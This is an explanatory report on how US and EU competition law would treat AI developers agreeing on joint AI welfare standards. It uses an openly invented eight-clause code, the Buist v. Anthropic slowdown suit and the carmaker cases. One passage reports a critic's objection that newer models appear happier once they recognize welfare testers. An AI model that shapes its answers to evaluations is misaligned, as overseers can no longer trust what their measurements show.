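# Antitrust limits on joint AI welfare standards agreed by competing developers

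## What a joint AI welfare standard is and where competition law meets it

A joint AI welfare standard is a set of rules on the treatment of AI systems that competing developers agree to follow. The rules might cover how to test a model for signs of distress, whether to keep a model after retiring it, or when to stop running it. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, restricts agreements between rivals that reduce competition, and a shared promise to run fewer models or hold back a release leaves customers with less to buy, whatever the reason for the promise. This part of the law usually does not apply to a single company that adopts the same rule on its own.

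### AI welfare and what developers have done about it

AI welfare means the interests an AI system would have if it could fare well or badly. Researchers disagree about whether any present system can. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argued that there is a "realistic possibility" that some systems will matter morally by around 2035, because they will be conscious or have a strong form of agency, and that AI companies have a responsibility to acknowledge the issue. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to run Microsoft AI, thinks this is wrong and dangerous. His *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) argues that consciousness very likely depends on living tissue. It also argues that much of the apparent evidence is circular, because a company trains a model on a document that treats the model's moral status as open, and the model then produces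 text that does the same. Institutions outside the industry have mostly taken Suleyman's side. *What should AI be to us?* (Ford, 2026) reported that the Associated Press now advises journalists that AI systems do not think or feel. Pope Leo XIV took the same position in an encyclical.

Nearly all the concrete measures so far come from one developer, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It announced a research program on model welfare in April 2025, and Axios' *Coming up* (2025) covered the announcement with some scepticism. Developers publish a report of test results, called a system card, with a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was its first to include a welfare assessment.

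On August 15, 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat product. According to *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025), Claude may do this only when repeated attempts at redirection have failed or when the user asks, and not when a user might be about to hurt someone. The user can immediately start a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic's reasons were a "pattern of apparent distress" in tests with users who sought harmful content and the low cost of the remedy.

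Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) binds the company to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview each model at retirement about its development and use. The company did not promise to act on the answers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (2025), wrote that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, it also kept the model available to paying users. But Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* makes no such promise for other models, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models the company serves. Storing a model is far cheaper than running it for customers, which matters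 for anything a joint standard might try to do.

The assessments have also grown. According to the law firm Akerman, by February 2026 Anthropic was tracking positive and negative affect, self-image, signs of internal conflict and emotional stability across thousands of test conversations. For a later model, Claude Mythos, it brought in a clinical psychiatrist and Eleos, an AI welfare research group. The June 2026 issue of the Digital Minds Newsletter reports that the results described the model as "psychologically settled". It also reports Mowshowitz's objection that newer models look markedly happier, on measurements of their internal states, once they recognize that the welfare team is asking. If so, the results may partly reflect how well a model has learned to respond to welfare tests.

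The latest measures concern how users treat AI. *What Do We Owe a Maybe-Conscious AI?* (Grawitch, 2026), citing The Verge, reported in October that Anthropic's policy now tells people not to be needlessly cruel to Claude. A month later, *Is artificial intelligence conscious?* (Sandle, 2026) mentioned new safeguards against abusive treatment. Elsewhere there is research but few practical measures. Two Google DeepMind researchers published a paper on how a society might handle deep disagreement over AI consciousness. One exception is Eon Systems, a start-up that simulates a fruit fly's brain. Its chief executive said that it keeps each run as short as possible, partly out of caution about what the digital fly might be experiencing.

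### No joint standard exists yet

As of early December 2026, no group of competing developers has announced a joint welfare standard, but developers have begun to make joint commitments on other subjects. On September 15, OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) compared it to the organization that oversees US brokers. Two weeks later, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House commitment on frontier AI. Its four points centre on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026). On December 4, the Ditchley Foundation launched principles that grew out of a meeting in Scotland between King Charles III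 and AI leaders. Its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) presents them as "human-centred", with AI in the service of people and the environment.

The closest thing to a rule about how a model should present its feelings is recommended practice 7014.1 from IEEE, the engineers' association that writes many technical standards. It deals with emulated empathy, meaning software that behaves as if it understood a user's emotions. According to the Emotional AI Lab, a working group of about 70 people spent 18 months on it and produced 29 recommendations. These concern the ethical use of empathy in products such as companions and assistants, rather than the welfare of the system itself.

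A joint standard need not favour welfare. Suleyman wants "collective norms" for the documents developers use to train their models, so that nobody trains a model to act as though it had feelings. An agreement between rival companies to adopt such norms would raise the same antitrust questions as an agreement to protect the models.

### Why developers might want one

The usual argument for a joint standard comes from AI safety. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) takes it from earlier work by Amanda Askell and colleagues, who described the race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem in which all the companies would be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes it does better by defecting. The same reasoning applies to welfare. If a developer has 10 million subscribers and a welfare rule costs it $1 per subscriber each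 month, it pays $120 million a year. If it raises its price, some customers leave for a rival that ignores the rule. If it doesn't, it has $120 million less than the rival to spend on the next model. The developer may drop the rule even though its managers believe in it and the rival's managers would have accepted it had everyone else done so.

How much a developer loses by acting alone depends on the rule. Anthropic expects most users never to notice the conversation-ending feature and calls storing weights low-cost, and it adopted both measures without waiting for other developers. Some customers also like such measures. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available partly because many users were fond of it. A developer loses little by going first with a cheap or popular measure, so the case for an agreement is weak. The case is stronger for more expensive rules and strongest for limits on how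 many models a company may run or release, but competition law also treats agreements on those limits most harshly.

### The example code

The eight-clause code below is an invented example that makes the legal questions concrete. Its signatories (the developers that have accepted it) and all its figures are also invented. The right-hand column gives the closest thing that any developer or standards group has actually done.

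| Clause | What each signatory promises | Nearest real practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To assess its models' welfare by a common method | Anthropic's own assessments |
| 2 | To exchange the results with the other signatories | A 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models |
| 3 | To store the weights of retired models | Anthropic's commitment of November 2025 |
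| 4 | To let models leave abusive conversations | Anthropic's feature of August 2025 |
| 5 | To offer no product designed to act out distress | IEEE 7014.1, in part |
| 6 | To keep to a cap on running certain models, which cuts the market's output by 10% | Eon's short simulation runs |
| 7 | To join a halt on releasing any model that passes an agreed indicator | None known for welfare |
| 8 | To refuse to deal with firms that do not sign | None known |

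Four developers sign the code. The market has 50 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, or $12 billion a year in total. The signatories hold 80% of it, which is 40 million subscribers and $9.6 billion a year. If output means subscriptions served, the cap in clause 6 removes 5 million subscriptions, or 10% of the market. The code does not bind other firms, so the whole cut falls on the signatories, who lose an eighth of their subscribers and drop to 35 million. The market shrinks by the full 10% only if the other firms take on none of the customers the signatories turn away.

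Clauses 1 and 7 depend on the signatories agreeing on a measure, but there is little science to guide their choice. The philosopher David Chalmers argues, in a survey of the available tests summarized by the Digital Minds Newsletter, that none of them can settle whether an AI system is conscious. Different methods may also give conflicting results. Anthropic was reporting that its models were unusually settled when the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published an index of "functional wellbeing" on which larger models score as less happy. The signatories would therefore have to negotiate which indicator to use. A judge may well ask who chose the threshold in clause 7 and whose products it stopped.

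### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, and the European Union's is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Section 1 declares illegal "every contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that is "in restraint of trade or commerce among the several States, or with foreign nations". Taken literally, this would cover almost any business contract, since every contract restricts what its parties can do. Since *Standard Oil* in 1911, the Supreme Court has read Section 1 as banning only unreasonable restraints.

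A plaintiff therefore has to prove that at least two separate firms made an agreement, that it restrains trade unreasonably, and that the restraint affects interstate or foreign commerce. Nobody would dispute the last element for a chatbot sold across the country. The agreement is the "key element", a phrase Felstead takes from the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors. Under the manual, a meeting of minds is enough, and prosecutors need not show that anyone took a step to carry out the plan. Four developers who agree on the cap in clause 6 could therefore commit the offence before any of them implements it. A developer that limits its own models without an understanding with anyone has made no agreement, so Section 1 does not apply.

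Courts decide whether a restraint is unreasonable in one of two main ways. Under the per se rule, they condemn some kinds of agreement without hearing any justification, because judges have seen such agreements do harm so often that they no longer think a separate inquiry is worth the effort. The rule covers price fixing, the division of markets and, ordinarily, output restrictions, which are agreements between competitors to make, develop or sell less than they otherwise would. In *United States v. Aiyer* (2022), a price-fixing case that Felstead cites, a federal appeals court held that it would have been a legal error even to consider the claimed benefits.

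Most other agreements come under the rule of reason, which requires a court to weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The court considers evidence about the market, the parties' share of it, and the effect on price, quality and output, and the defendants can explain the agreement's purpose. Courts decide most American antitrust cases this way. They use a shortened "quick look" version for arrangements whose harm would be obvious to anyone with a basic understanding of economics.

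Courts do not apply the same test to every output restriction. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court called such restrictions a paradigm of what the Sherman Act forbids, but still applied the rule of reason because college teams cannot play one another without first agreeing on some rules. Developers would have difficulty defending clause 6 on that ground, because they already sell chatbots without such an agreement.

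### Who can sue, and for how much

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil cases, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal ones. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents, and private parties, who bring most antitrust suits, can sue too. A 2026 lawsuit over the slowing of AI has already put the question of cooperation between developers before a court. Under the example code, the obvious private plaintiffs are subscribers who paid more because of the cap and a firm that the signatories shut out under clause 8. That clause is a group boycott, an agreement between competitors not to deal with a particular firm or kind of firm.

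A criminal violation of Section 1 is a felony, punishable by fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and $1 million for an individual, and up to ten years in prison. A separate federal sentencing law can raise the fine to twice the gain or loss from the offense. In practice, prosecutors bring criminal charges only for conduct that falls under the per se rule, mainly price fixing, bid rigging and market division. In civil cases, a court can order the parties to stop the conduct.

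Treble damages are usually the larger exposure for a company with many customers. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, a private plaintiff who wins recovers three times the proven loss plus attorneys' fees, whether the court applies the rule of reason or the per se rule. Suppose the cap in clause 6 lets the signatories raise their monthly price from $20 to $21. Their 35 million remaining subscribers would overpay by $35 million a month, or $420 million a year, and the trebled award for one year would be $1.26 billion. A court can hold any one signatory liable for the entire sum, and that signatory has no right under federal law to make the others pay their share.

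Most of these cases would never come to judgment, but the prospect of one may be enough to deter companies from cooperating. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that companies may give up cooperation that would probably survive in court, because the legal expense and reputational damage of an investigation outweigh what they expect to gain. Companies seem more likely to give up welfare rules than safety rules for this reason, because their lawyers can at least point to the disaster that a safety agreement might prevent, whereas the benefit of a welfare agreement goes to systems that may have no welfare.

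## Deciding whether the companies have made an agreement

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so developers sued over a joint welfare standard might first argue that they never made one. Cartels seldom sign a contract, so judges and juries usually have to infer the agreement from what the companies did and said. The Supreme Court has explained in four decisions when they may do so.

### Acting alone, acting in parallel and agreeing

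Rivals often do the same thing without having agreed to. Suppose one developer raises its monthly price from $20 to $21, and the others see that it has lost few customers and follow a week later. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism. Each company takes account of the others but makes its own decision. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), a dispute over the pricing of cheap cigarettes, the Supreme Court called the process "not in itself unlawful", even though customers may pay more than they would in a competitive market. The law tolerates it partly because a court could hardly order a company to ignore its competitors.

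*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) requires a complaint to include facts that make an agreement plausible. Parallel conduct plus an assertion of conspiracy is not enough. The regional phone companies mostly stayed out of one another's territories, and telephone and internet customers sued, alleging that the companies had agreed to do so. The Court rejected the complaint because each company had good reasons to stay in its own territory anyway. Nor was the Court persuaded by the customers' quotation from the chief executive of one company, Qwest, who said that competing in a neighbour's territory might "turn a quick dollar but that doesn't make it right".

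*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) shows what turns matching behavior into an agreement. The manager of two Texas cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to make the cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents for major films and stop showing those films in double bills. Nobody proved that the distributors had discussed the letter with one another, but they largely did what he asked, and the Court upheld a finding of conspiracy. The letter named all eight distributors, so each knew that the others had received the same request. Each risked losing business if it complied alone and stood to gain if everyone complied. The new terms were a sharp break with past practice, and the distributors did not call as witnesses the executives who had made the decision. The Court held that it was enough that the distributors joined in "knowing that concerted action was contemplated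 and invited".

Lawyers now call this kind of evidence "plus factors". An invitation from a common partner is not always a plus factor. In *In re Musical Instruments* (2015), the federal appeals court that covers California upheld the dismissal of a case against guitar makers that had all adopted minimum advertised prices under pressure from a large retailer, Guitar Center. Each maker had its own reason to please an important customer, and attending the same trade association meetings did not show that the makers had agreed with one another.

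The fourth decision, *American Needle v. NFL* (2010), concerns companies that act through a shared body. American football teams licensed their logos through a company they owned together. That company gave Reebok the exclusive right to make branded caps, and a cap maker that had lost its license sued. The league argued that the teams were a single business for this purpose and so could not make an agreement with one another. The Court unanimously disagreed, because the teams owned their trademarks separately and could have competed to license them. The shared company's decisions were therefore agreements among the teams. Four developers that set up a joint welfare board and let it write their rules would be in much the same position.

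### Proposals made in public

An agreement need not be secret to violate Section 1, and a public statement can work as an offer if rivals understand it as one and take it up. In 2006 the FTC brought a case against Valassis, one of two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, after its chief executive used an earnings call to set out the terms on which it would end a price war with the other publisher. The FTC relied on its own statute, which lets it challenge such an offer even if nobody accepts it. Private plaintiffs cannot use that statute, so they have to sue under Section 1 and show that somebody accepted.

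Wording therefore matters. A company that announces "we will store the weights of retired models" has stated a policy, whereas "we will do it if our rivals do" is much closer to an offer. In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute published an essay with a similar condition, stating that Anthropic expected to slow down or temporarily pause development if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026) pointed out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a market leader was publicly offering to halt work on its most lucrative products if its competitors halted theirs.

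### Buist v. Anthropic

*Buist v. Anthropic*, the lawsuit over the slowing of AI, rests on a series of statements. In one, signed in July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The statement also called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that a working group of company representatives has met regularly since that month.

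In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The plaintiffs rely on a passage that called for "industry-wide coordination" and on another that, they allege, described how companies could slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Amodei recognized the legal problem. He asked the US government to mediate or at least enable discussions among developers, and said that it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

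The replies came the same day. Levine (2026) summarizes the plaintiffs' account of them in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*. Within about an hour, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, maker of the Grok chatbot, reposted the proposal with the words "Dario is right". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward and linked it to an industry-wide standards body he had proposed two months earlier.

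Two days later Altman said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work. On September 15 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Four paying subscribers filed suit in the Northern District of California on September 18. The plaintiffs, who are in Florida and California according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, want to represent a nationwide class of people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. In a single count under Section 1, they argue that competitors who agree to hold back improvements to their products have restricted output and quality. They ask for treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

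The plaintiffs' evidence of agreement is unusual. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies only on executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. The first inference seems weak, because a company that asks for permission may only be trying to find out what is allowed, and the plaintiffs themselves say they do not object to a request for an exemption.

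They object to rivals replacing separate decisions with a collective one. They do not object to a company that slows down on its own for safety, and they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Developers that sincerely cared about AI welfare would face the same objection if they agreed with each other to limit their models.

The claimed injury is harder to establish than the statements. The subscribers claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning that the price stayed the same while the models improved more slowly than they would have under competition, whereas subscribers usually complain that a price rose. They concede that the effect has not yet reached any product on sale, because the alleged agreement dates only from September and development takes months, but they argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release. To award damages,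 a jury would have to estimate how good the models would have been if nobody had agreed to slow down.

### How the companies may defend themselves

The plaintiffs in *Buist* have more to support their claim than the customers in *Twombly* had. They can name the day, the people and the words, and the July statement gives them evidence of motive, since its signatories acknowledged that competition made it hard to slow down alone. The closest precedent is *Interstate Circuit*, in which a cinema manager's letter played the role that Amodei's essay plays here. But the film distributors in that case went on to change their contracts, while the *Buist* plaintiffs cannot point to a delayed model. Section 1 does not require anyone to carry out the plan, so the lack of a delayed model does not defeat the claim of an agreement, but it does make the claim harder to prove. Private plaintiffs must also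 show an injury.

The companies will probably argue that their executives agreed with an opinion but made no promises to one another. "Dario is right" doesn't specify a rate of progress, a date or a model. Altman's remark about not waiting for an exemption referred to "the work of providing this confidence", which could as easily mean audits as slower releases. Talks about a standards body are also consistent with a plan to share test methods without changing any release schedule. The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest. The July signatories and the talks that Lehane disclosed involved the other three companies, so the plaintiffs have little more than Musk's post to use against it.

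Some of the evidence concerns appeals to the government, and US law generally protects joint lobbying. The companies can also argue that the alleged injury is speculative, and any whose subscriber terms require arbitration may try to keep the dispute out of court. A separate case against Microsoft suggests how a California judge might respond to such arguments. ChatGPT users alleged that Microsoft had weakened OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud computing. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reported that the judge refused to send the claims to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim. That suit relied on a quite different theory, so the ruling is only a rough guide.

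According to Levine, by October 3 the plaintiffs had served all four companies and none had responded. OpenAI's response was due on October 14 and the others' on October 15. The court had not certified a class. The first case conference, before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins, is scheduled for December 23.

The Trump administration has dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In November, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation and lists steps that Anthropic has voluntarily taken towards them. The plaintiffs say they accept both legislation and separate action by each company. But the September exchange has made separate action harder to interpret. If another developer now takes similar steps, it may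 have decided to do so independently, but a plaintiff could argue that it is carrying out an agreement.

### Coordinated pausing

The slowdown the executives discussed had few details. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had worked out a much more precise scheme in 2023, called coordinated pausing. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers are told and pause work on similar models. The capability is then investigated and brought under control, and everyone resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

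Alaga and Schuett described several versions, including one in which the law would require the pause. Felstead assessed the antitrust risk of the three that depend on the companies themselves:

| Version | How it works | Felstead's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure | Little concern, because there is no agreement |
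| Shared auditor | Each developer signs a separate contract with one auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses | More defensible than a direct agreement, but still risky |
| Pausing agreement | The developers promise one another to pause | High: a court may treat it as an output restriction and condemn it under the per se rule |

A shared auditor makes the question difficult because the developers have promised one another nothing on paper, yet one developer's output can depend on a competitor's result. For example, Anthropic might have to stop work on a model because a similar OpenAI model failed a test. Felstead concludes that these cross-commitments work like a coordinated restraint. Antitrust lawyers call the arrangement hub and spoke, with the auditor as the hub and each contract as a spoke. To prove an agreement among the developers, a plaintiff must also show a rim, meaning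 some understanding that connects them to one another. *Interstate Circuit* had a rim because each distributor knew that the plan depended on the others, while the guitar makers' case had none. An auditor's contract that makes one developer pause when another's model fails would put such an understanding in writing.

The voluntary version has the opposite weakness, which is that developers may not follow it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in an open letter that attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no developer paused. Felstead's explanation is that none of them could be confident that the others would follow. To be confident of that, a developer will want a written trigger, inspections, prompt notice of failed tests and a penalty for anyone who cheats.

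A plaintiff would look for the same things. The written trigger defines the restraint, and the penalty shows that each company had an obligation to the others to comply. The inspection reports would show whether it did. The features that would make a pause effective also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are, which Felstead calls the "real quagmire."

The problem is most serious for developers that hope to keep their arrangement informal. If they sign a contract openly, nobody will dispute that they agreed, so inspections add little to the proof and might even help show that the restraint went no further than its stated purpose. A developer acting alone can hire its own auditor and publish the findings, which gives rivals some assurance without promising them anything. But rivals have no remedy if the developer changes its mind, and a developer that fears losing customers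 may consider a remedy essential.

### Three ways to adopt the example code

Suppose first that each of the four developers publishes its own welfare policy and the policies all match the example code. A court would ask whether each policy made sense for a developer that did not know what the others would do. The answer differs from clause to clause.

| Clause | Would a developer adopt it alone? | What four matching policies would suggest |
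|---|---|---|
| 1. Common assessment method | It would assess its own models, but has less reason to use its rivals' method | Little, unless the methods match in detail |
| 2. Exchange of results | No, because an exchange needs a partner | The exchange is itself an arrangement between companies |
| 3. Storing weights | Yes, it is cheap | Very little |
| 4. Leaving abusive conversations | Yes, few users notice | Very little |
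| 5. No acted distress | Perhaps, for its reputation | More if the developer gives up significant sales |
| 6. Cap on running models | Rarely, because customers can go elsewhere | A likely understanding |
| 7. Halt on releases | Rarely, because rivals gain a lead | A likely understanding, above all if one developer's result stops another's release |
| 8. Refusal to deal with non-signers | Hardly, because "signing" assumes a shared text | A very likely understanding |

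The cap illustrates how a plaintiff would argue from motive. Assume that each of the four signatories has 10 million subscribers paying $20 a month, and that serving a subscriber costs $15. Each signatory then earns $50 million a month before other costs. If one adopts the cap alone, it falls to 8.75 million subscribers, cannot raise its price because its rivals have not raised theirs, and earns $43.75 million. If all four adopt the cap and the price rises to $21, each earns $6 on each of 8.75 million subscribers, or $52.5 million. A developer therefore loses $6.25 million a month if it adopts the cap alone but gains $2.5 million if all four adopt it. The Court found the same incentive in *Interstate Circuit*, and a jury might infer an agreement from it even if every executive was thinking only about the models' welfare.

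Developers that want to avoid making an agreement by adopting separate policies need to keep those policies separate in practice. Each should decide on its own timetable, record reasons that hold regardless of what its rivals do, and stay free to change its policy without telling them first. It should also avoid announcing that it will act once others have committed. Anthropic, for example, did not attach that condition to its promise to store model weights.

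If the developers all sign one text, there is little doubt that they have made an agreement. Calling the text voluntary or non-binding would not change this, because Section 1 requires only a meeting of minds, even if no court would enforce the promise. Signing does not make the code illegal, but it does mean the developers must defend each clause on its effects. They may reasonably accept that burden for clauses 3 and 4, which take almost nothing away from customers.

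The third route is for each developer to contract with the same outside board. If the developers own the board or control its votes, *American Needle* suggests that a court would treat its rules as their agreement. An independent board puts them in a better position, but a plaintiff could still use the contracts as evidence that the developers agreed with one another, which is the "rim" of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. A developer provides that evidence if it signs only on condition that the other three sign, or if it agrees to stop a release because a competitor's model passed the indicator in clause 7.

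The board could offer a contract with less antitrust risk to any developer that wanted one, whether or not others had signed. Each developer would halt only its own model, based on its own test results, and the board would not share those results with competitors. This would remove most of the written evidence of an agreement, though a plaintiff could still look for one in emails and meetings. It would also weaken the halt clause, because a developer whose model reached the indicator would have to hold it back while its rivals kept releasing theirs.

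## Sorting the clauses by their effect on products and output

Once the four developers have signed the example code, a court examines how each clause affects products and output. Those effects largely determine which legal test it applies.

### How a court chooses the test

Judges begin with the restriction itself. They apply the per se rule, which allows no justification, to a practice that on its face would "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output". In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court quoted that phrase from an earlier case.

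Developers who agree to limit price or output may not escape the per se rule just because AI is new and judges know little about it. In a footnote in *NCAA*, the Court said that such agreements between competitors are usually suspect enough for the rule, whatever the industry. Felstead cites the case for the idea that courts may decline to apply the rule where they lack experience of an arrangement, but the Court stated that its decision did not rest on inexperience.

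The NCAA governs American college sport. Its television plan let each football team appear at most six times in two seasons, and two networks each agreed to pay at least $131.75 million over four years. NBC then offered the big football colleges a better deal. When the NCAA threatened to discipline any college that accepted it, the universities of Oklahoma and Georgia sued.

The NCAA lost even though the Court applied the rule of reason. Teams need a common rule on the size of the field, but not on the number of games they may televise. The trial court had found that many more games would have been televised without the NCAA's television plan, and that the fees did not reflect viewer demand. More than 200 stations carried Oklahoma's game against Southern California, yet each team received the same fee as The Citadel and Appalachian State, whose game aired on four.

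The NCAA also argued that it had no market power, which is the ability to charge more than a competitive market would allow. The Court found that it did have market power, and held that a "naked" restriction on price or output, one whose only function is to limit competition, needs a justification even without proof of such power.

An agreement on price can escape the per se rule if it makes something new possible. *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979) concerned the blanket license, which lets a broadcaster play every song in a large catalogue for one fee. The composers' organizations negotiated the fee for all their members, so CBS called it price fixing. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the license was not a naked restraint, because it combined selling, monitoring and enforcement that individual composers would have found difficult and expensive, and sent the case back for review under the rule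 of reason. Five years later, in *NCAA*, the Court contrasted the football plan, which limited what colleges could sell, with the blanket license, which left composers free to sell their own songs separately and did not limit how much music they sold.

The quick look falls between the per se rule and a full trial of the market evidence. The Court limited its use in *California Dental Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (1999), which concerned a dentists' association that restricted how its members advertised prices, discounts and quality. A federal appeals court had condemned the restrictions after a quick look, but five of the nine justices thought they needed closer review, because patients find it hard to judge dental work and the restrictions might have protected them from misleading claims. The majority wrote that there is generally no sharp line between obviously harmful restrictions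 and those that need more study. A court should conduct an "enquiry meet for the case", so defendants who plausibly explain how a restriction helps customers should get a fuller examination.

A short review can also favor defendants if a restriction is obviously harmless. The NCAA asked for very lenient review of its limits on what colleges could give athletes, arguing that it was a joint venture. The U.S. Supreme Court (2021) refused in *NCAA v. Alston* and applied the ordinary rule of reason because the NCAA had monopoly power in its market. Four developers with 80% of subscribers would have difficulty getting a more lenient review than the NCAA did.

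### When a restriction serves a joint project

Lawyers call a restriction ancillary if it supports a separate, lawful project that the companies are carrying out together. Courts then judge it under the rule of reason, even if it would be illegal per se on its own.

*Polk Bros. v. Forest City* (1985) is the standard example. An appliance retailer and a home-improvement retailer built a store together near Chicago and promised not to sell each other's main products there. On its own, such a promise would divide a market, which is illegal per se. But neither company would have wanted to share a building with a direct competitor, so the promise helped get the store built. In a passage Felstead quotes, Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that courts normally apply the rule of reason where "cooperation contributes to productivity through integration of efforts".

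The federal appeals court that covers California set two conditions in *Aya Healthcare v. AMN Healthcare* (2021), a dispute between two agencies that supplied travelling nurses. The restriction must be subordinate to a separate, legitimate transaction, and it must be reasonably necessary to that transaction's purpose. The agencies had been working together to fill hospital jobs, and one agency's promise not to recruit the other's staff met both conditions.

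Suppose the signatories pay for a shared laboratory that develops welfare tests. A rule that each must supply models for testing, or keep the laboratory's unpublished methods confidential, is probably ancillary, since the laboratory could hardly operate without such rules. The cap in clause 6 is not ancillary, even if it appears in the same document, because the laboratory would work just as well if every signatory ran as many models as it liked.

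The developers could try a more ambitious argument based on *NCAA*. In that case, the Court accepted that college football is a distinct product, and that the colleges could preserve it only by mutual agreement. A college that alone refused to pay its players, for example, might soon have stopped winning games. The developers might say that a "welfare-assured" chatbot is also a distinct product that depends on common rules. This argument has some force for a label with published conditions, but it does not justify requiring a developer that sells a labelled service to restrict its unlabelled ones too.

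### Agreements that hold back quality or technology

A joint standard can cause an antitrust problem even if it doesn't reduce the number of subscriptions, because companies also compete on how good their products are and how soon they improve them. Two cases against carmakers concerned agreements affecting this kind of competition.

In 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association under Section 1, alleging that they had conspired to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution-control equipment. One of the devices fed unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine and cost customers $5 to $10. According to TIME's *Cooperation or Conspiracy*, the government claimed that the companies could have installed it a year earlier but agreed to wait. The carmakers denied wrongdoing. Chrysler argued that the charges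 would discourage the joint work on pollution that the government wanted.

A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without issuing an indictment, and the parties settled the civil case through a consent decree, a court order to which both sides agree. Several states, cities and counties tried to block the settlement, because a judgment against the carmakers would have helped them claim treble damages. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California rejected their challenge in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, and the Supreme Court affirmed in 1970. The case is a weak precedent because the carmakers admitted nothing and no judge decided which test applied.

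The decree is more useful as a guide to what enforcers object to. The court's revised version, *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), prohibited the companies from agreeing "to delay installation of Devices or otherwise restrain individual decisions as to installation dates", but expressly allowed otherwise lawful agreements for joint research. With "release" in place of "installation", the prohibition closely describes clause 7. The carmakers had allegedly held back a device that reduced harm, whereas the signatories would hold back a model they feared might suffer. But in both cases customers lose the benefit of companies competing to be first.

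The European case went further. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group (Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche) held technical meetings about a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. With a larger tank, a car can use more fluid between refills and so clean its exhaust more thoroughly. According to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), the companies coordinated tank sizes and the distance between refills from June 2009 to October 2014. They also exchanged estimates of how much AdBlue their cars would use. The Commission concluded that this limited competition to clean exhaust better than the law required.

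The fines came to €875,189,000. Euronews reported in *EU fines German car makers €875 million for colluding* (2021) that the Volkswagen group agreed to pay €502,362,000. BMW's fine was the remaining €372,827,000. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel, according to EU Reporter's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition*.

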